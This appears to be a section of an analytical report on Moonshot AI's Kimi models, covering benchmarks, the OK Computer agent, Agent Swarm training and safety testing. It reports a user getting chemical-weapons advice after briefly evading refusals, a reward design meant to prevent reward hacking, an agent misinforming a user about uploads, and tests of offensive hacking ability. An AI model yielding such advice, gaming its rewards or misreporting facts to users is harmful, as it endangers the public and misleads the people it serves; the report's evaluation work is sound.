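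K2 Thinking scored 60.2% on BrowseComp, against a human baseline of 29.2%. This is a real achievement in search, though a model that can take 300 steps to find one obscure fact has an obvious advantage over a person with only a few hours.

A run of 300 calls can also fill K2 Thinking's context window, even though it holds 256,000 tokens, twice as many as K2's. When that happened, Moonshot's harness hid all previous tool outputs, and the model had to rely on what it had written about them. This is cruder than Kimi-Researcher's context management, which let the model choose what to keep. It also removes the evidence while leaving any mistaken conclusions in place, which is a problem if errors lead to more errors.

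Moonshot reported that K2 Thinking scored 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks screened by people. The score was an average of five runs in Moonshot's own harness. K2 had scored 65.8%. The chat version on kimi.com used fewer tools and made fewer calls, so its users could not expect to reproduce these results.

### Independent tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model in November 2025. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones and only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. These are some of its scores, in percent:

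| Test | GPT-5 | K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 |

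CAISI's software score for Kimi K2 Thinking is 15 points below Moonshot's, but most of that gap probably comes from the test setup. GPT-5 also scored about 12 points lower in CAISI's test than the 74.9% reported in *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*.

On the tests in the table, K2 Thinking nearly matched GPT-5 in science and general knowledge but was far behind in cybersecurity, where a model has to act. This fits Yang's view that agent skill is partly separate from reasoning, but it is awkward for Moonshot, which built the model as a "thinking agent".

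Kimi K2 Thinking's best independent result as an agent was 93% on τ²-Bench Telecom, the highest score Artificial Analysis had measured on that test. The benchmark has the model act as a customer service agent with access to tools. K2 was trained with simulated users and tools, and Moonshot's report names an earlier version of the benchmark as a template for evaluating tool use. The score therefore suggests that the training worked on tasks of this kind, but it is weaker evidence that the skill carries over to unfamiliar ones. Vals AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* ranks the model 8th of 41 on a case-law test but only 31st of 40 as a finance agent.

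METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. K2 Thinking's time horizon was 58 minutes, compared with about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 1 hour 34 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which was released seven months before K2 Thinking. METR ran K2 Thinking through an outside host, which may have lowered its result. Still, a long chain of calls is clearly different from a long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents often need fewer actions than people do, so 300 calls may be a sign of difficulty as much as ability.

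The LessWrong review *Kimi K2 Thinking* collected users' praise for the model's writing and thoroughness, and their complaints about speed, invented sources and reasoning loops that never produced an answer. David Manheim reported that the model gave detailed advice on making chemical weapons after minimal effort to get round its refusals. Moonshot had trained K2 against such attempts, using one model to write attacks and another to judge the responses. If Manheim's experience was typical, that training was inadequate.

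As of late 2026, these scores are well behind those of the leading models. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, which is longer than METR's tasks can measure reliably. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. At release, it scored just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many tests, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

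### What Moonshot said on Reddit

On 11 November 2025, five days after the release, Yang and colleagues answered questions on Reddit. Some users complained about long waits and a gap between the model's rankings and their own experience. Yang replied that Moonshot was putting absolute performance first for now and would improve token efficiency and consistency in later versions, according to *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025). Moonshot's recap credits the "Kimi Team" with a similar answer, that training favoured "relatively more thinking tokens to achieve the best results".

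Artificial Analysis counted 140 million tokens when K2 Thinking completed its tests, about twice as many as GPT-5 used and the most it had seen from any model. Moonshot's standard service produced around 8 tokens a second. At that speed, a run of 300 steps with 500 tokens each would take more than five hours. The faster service, at about 50 tokens a second, would still need 50 minutes. Moonshot had already roughly doubled the model's speed by training it to work with most of its weights stored in four bits each. K2's report had listed limits on answer length among its changes to reinforcement learning, so Moonshot chose to let K2 Thinking be verbose.

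The team had built a version with a million-token context window, but said it kept the window at 256,000 tokens because the longer one was "too expensive to serve at that moment". Both were far short of the billion-token context Yang had imagined in early 2024.

Yang also addressed a CNBC report, citing an unnamed source, that training had cost $4.6 million. According to Lv, he said this "is not an official number" and that the cost is hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments". TMTPost's *China’s Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking* words this answer differently and attributes several polished remarks to Yang that appear in neither Lv's account nor Moonshot's recap, so they are unsafe to quote as his.

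The figure is plausible for K2's main training run alone. The team said it used Nvidia's H800 chips, which were made for the Chinese market, and K2's report gives 15.5 trillion tokens for that run. Multiplying the active parameters by the number of tokens and by six, a common rule of thumb, gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If an H800 runs at 40% of its peak speed and costs $2 an hour, the run would take around two million chip-hours and cost a little over $4 million. This rough estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and all the later training that taught K2 Thinking to reason between tool calls.

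## OK Computer: how the model became an agent product

In late September 2025 (sources give dates from the 24th to the 26th), about six weeks before K2 Thinking came out, Moonshot began offering K2 as an agent through a new mode in the Kimi chatbot called OK Computer. The user describes a job, and the model works on it for up to tens of minutes before delivering a finished product, such as a multi-page website, an editable slide deck, or an interactive dashboard built from up to a million rows of data. The name refers to a Radiohead album. Moonshot now calls the mode Kimi Agent. According to Liu, the company changed the name because the original was too obscure.

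The model has more than 20 tools, including a file system, a browser, a terminal for running commands, and image and audio generators. Moonshot said it had trained K2 to use them through end-to-end reinforcement learning. OK Computer applied this approach much more broadly than Kimi-Researcher, which had only three tools and one kind of output. Moonshot also limited how often people could use OK Computer. AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer*, an entry in a catalogue of agents hosted by MIT, lists three free trials, then monthly plans of 10 uses for 49 yuan, 20 for 99 or 40 for 199, all about five yuan per use.

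### From a prompt to a website

Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi Agent Mode* includes a sample request for an online voting tool. The model first breaks the request into subtasks and displays a plan, which the user can follow as it works. It researches what the tool needs, decides on the features and layout, and writes the code, taking on roles such as product manager, designer and front-end engineer. If something fails, such as a button that doesn't record a vote, the model is supposed to detect the problem, change its plan and try again without asking the user. It can then put the site online and give the user a link, the code and the intermediate files.

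A developer might write these roles into a workflow, but here the model selects which ones to use and when. Moonshot describes the result as a prototype, which seems right. A page made only of HTML, CSS and JavaScript runs separately in each visitor's browser, so a real vote would also need a server to store the ballots and a way to stop people voting twice. Moonshot offers the service to people with no coding background, who may not think to check for either.

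### What early users found

In *Ok Computer by Kimi*, Madan (2025) was impressed with the agent. She asked for a spreadsheet of stocks that had gained more than 100% in six months and stocks that had lost more than 100%. The agent noticed that no stock can lose more than 100% and looked for the biggest losers instead. It produced a dashboard of 40 stocks with downloadable data, apparently in under ten minutes. She found OK Computer faster but less thorough than the rival agent Manus, and roughly level with ChatGPT's agent. However, she mostly judged how complete and attractive the results were, and doesn't mention checking the figures.

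In *Kimi’s useless “OK Computer” agent*, Ludditus, a less happy user, describes asking the agent to repair a desktop program. The agent warned that it worked best on websites, then invited him to upload the project as a ZIP file, which the site rejected. It then suggested uploading the files one at a time. By the time he asked whether it could read a GitHub repository instead, he had used up his quota and the agent had built nothing. The task was an odd choice, but the agent had also given him false information about its own upload page. A better model would not necessarily fix that, because information about what the site accepts has to come from the harness.

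The Chinese review *Kimi OK Computer,我很矛盾的评价* (2025) found that searching, coding and deployment ran smoothly, but that the underlying model held the agent back. Its choice of tools felt "rigid", like that of a student trained to pass tests.

### "The model is the product"

Moonshot's help page gives "the model is the product" as the principle behind the agent. The page is unsigned, and Yang does not appear to have used the phrase in public, so it is safer to attribute it to the company. His argument for training agent skill into the model is close to this principle, and AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* reports that he and his team call themselves stubborn AGI purists who put their vision of the future ahead of the product. But in his early 2024 interview with Overseas Unicorn, he said that AGI and the product were both ends in themselves, and he expected user data to matter more eventually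 than further scaling of the base model.

His employees think this way too. When Liu asked people at Moonshot what mattered most, almost all answered "the model". One early product employee thought DeepSeek had broken through because of its model, and that the product team would have more to work with once Kimi's model caught up.

The slogan can be tested if it means that value moves from the harness into the trained model as models improve. Two predictions follow, and one could be right while the other is wrong. The first is that a good harness will improve a strong model's performance less than a weak one's. The second is that customers and profits will go to the company that trains the model, even if other companies build good software around it.

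The chat version of K2 Thinking could not be expected to match the published scores, which shows that the harness still mattered in November 2025. To show that the harness was becoming less important, Moonshot would have to repeat this comparison over several generations of models.

The business evidence is mixed. According to Fortune, SpaceX was planning in July 2026 to pay $60 billion for Cursor, which had based one of its top products on K2.5. That is more than Moonshot's own valuation. The comparison is rough because Cursor has customers and a popular product as well as a model, but a great deal of value stayed with the company closest to the user. Open weights make this more likely because other companies can build on the model.

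Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports, however, that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A better model can evidently bring in customers, but they may not stay. Ermao lists the features that Kimi had added within a few months, from slides and spreadsheets to coding and web research, and argues that its strong technology has not given it an equally strong product position. This is a serious problem for the slogan, because if the model is all there is to the product, users have little reason to stay when a competitor releases a better one.

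### Agent Swarm

With K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, Moonshot moved another part of the harness into training. In Agent Swarm, a trained coordinator decides whether to divide a task and can create up to 100 sub-agents to work on the parts in parallel.

The coordinator tends to fall back to doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse in its report on *Kimi K2.5*. A likely reason is that delegation goes badly at first. The coordinator hands out vague or overlapping jobs, the final answer is wrong, and reinforcement learning makes delegation less likely before the coordinator has learned to do it well. Moonshot therefore trained it with three rewards:

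r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards creating sub-agents, the second rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete, and the third rewards the quality of the final result. With only the first and third, the coordinator could earn reward by creating many sub-agents with no useful work. The second term makes this harder, though the coordinator could still assign trivial subtasks that are certain to be completed. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training only the quality of the final result was rewarded. This is a sensible precaution against the reward hacking that Yang complains of in managing people.

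Moonshot also limited each attempt by its "critical steps", which measure roughly how long the work takes when parts of it run in parallel. The count for each stage is the coordinator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the task is to look up 30 companies and each takes 10 steps, a single agent needs 300 steps. A coordinator that uses one step to create 30 sub-agents and another to combine their answers needs only 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 critical steps. If it gives 20 of the companies to one sub-agent, that sub-agent takes 200 steps and the total rises to 202. The coordinator therefore learns to divide work evenly. This makes the swarm faster than a single agent, but it doesn't save computation, because the swarm still does about 300 steps of work.

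On broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. It also raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed items and wrong ones, from 72.8% to 79.0%. The training tasks favoured parallel work, such as searching many independent sources or downloading many files. A swarm would probably help much less with debugging, where each step depends on the last.

Moonshot's most striking figure was a rise from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp, but this probably overstates what the swarm contributed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the model card for the next version, lists K2.5 at 74.9% without the swarm. Context management probably explains the higher single-agent score, and a swarm needs it less because each sub-agent has its own context window. If so, context management added about 14 points and the swarm only 3.5 more.

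### From K2.6 to K3.1 Pro

K2.6 followed on 20 April 2026. It scored 83.2% on BrowseComp alone and 86.3% with a swarm, which could now include up to 300 sub-agents taking 4,000 steps between them. The new model by itself beat the old model's swarm, as the claim about value moving into the model would predict. But the swarm removed about 14% of K2.5's remaining errors and 18% of K2.6's, so there is no sign here that a better model needs it less. (The swarm is also partly trained skill, so it isn't a clean measure of the harness.)

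Moonshot said that K2.6 had coded continuously for 13 hours in testing, writing or changing more than 4,000 lines, and could run for up to five days inside third-party agent programs such as OpenClaw. These figures show how long the model can run, but not how often long runs succeed. In February the company had also begun hosting OpenClaw for its users as Kimi Claw, an always-on agent with long-term memory. Kimi Work later brought Moonshot's agents to the user's own computer, so the company was building and hosting a lot of software around the model, even though it believed the model mattered most.

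K3 came out on 16 July with a context window of a million tokens, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* says K3 was built to carry long tasks through to a finished file, much as OK Computer had tried to do. K3 came first on WebDev Arena, where people compare websites made by different models. It was rated 1,678 and Claude Fable 5 was rated 1,634, which implies people would prefer K3's site to Claude Fable 5's about 56% of the time.

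The October model, K3.1 Pro, is the best evidence that training itself still adds a lot. Moonshot trained K3 further to make it, mainly through reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains", according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index run by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, 11 points more than its predecessor, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical work in a terminal, Moonshot reported 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

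In one internal test, K3.1 Pro built a simulated human that could walk. Over 167 rounds, it ran experiments, diagnosed failures and revised the controller. The figure collapsed within seconds at first, but eventually walked for 11.2 seconds. When changing the reward did not improve the arm movements, the model tested the simulator's dynamics directly. This example was hand-picked, but it involves far more of the work of a real project than finding one obscure fact on the web does.

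Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot ran most of the model's benchmarks inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. The model works well in software that another company designed, which is encouraging for Yang's hope that agent skill will carry over to new settings. Moonshot's choice also suggests that a good harness was still worth having, even if it came from a competitor.

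### What Moonshot disclosed about OK Computer's safety

The AI Agent Index lists two ways for users to keep control of OK Computer. They can pause or stop it at any time, and they can see a very short log of its actions, such as the pages it searched and the files it wrote. The Index found no visible reasoning in the log. According to Moonshot's later help page, users can view the agent's reasoning, so this may have improved.

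The Index lists "None found" for almost everything else about safety, including a safety framework, technical guardrails, sandboxing (isolating the agent from systems it could damage), risk evaluations and testing by outsiders. These entries cover only public documents, so Moonshot may well have isolated the agent on its servers and tested it privately. It had also trained K2 against attempts to get round its refusals. But a user deciding whether to trust the agent with company files could not find out how well any of this worked. The Index also found no known incidents, which is equally weak evidence that there were none.

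### What changed in 2026

Outside testing arrived with K3, when Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI examined its hacking ability. They published their results on 23 July, before the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, well behind the best American models, which reached step 28.5. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real networks could be harder to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

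Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (August 2026) tested the model for honesty, misaligned behaviour, resistance to jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge. The audit covers both Moonshot's hosted version and the downloaded weights, which matters because anyone running the weights can leave out Moonshot's filter. The hosted version ran with reasoning on and the downloaded version with it off, so a difference between their results could come from the hosting or the reasoning. Moonshot published a technical report with K3's weights, according to The Decoder, but does not appear to have published a separate safety report.

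According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company went further in October and removed security-related data from K3.1 Pro's training while keeping general programming tasks. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version trained with that data. Each had up to three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, given the source code and a short hint. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released one on 81.0%.

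The released model therefore failed about twice as often, but it was still highly capable, and stronger than K3. Removing data is a better safeguard for open weights than teaching a model to refuse, because users can train refusals away more easily than they can train on the missing data. The reduction was small, which suggests that much of the hacking ability comes from general programming skill. Yang worried that agents' skills would carry over too poorly, but here they carried over well enough to make up for much of the removed data.

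TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face offers the weights under the company's own licence. Publishing the comparison beforehand was useful, and it would be more useful if Moonshot let an outside group run the same test on both versions.

Filtering out hacking data does little to prevent an agent's everyday mistakes. Kimi Work reportedly asks for confirmation before taking actions, which is a better safeguard against them and an important one on a personal computer. The requests would be most useful for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files, sending messages or spending money. If the agent asks about every file, people will start approving without reading, and nobody could usefully review all 4,000 steps of a large swarm.
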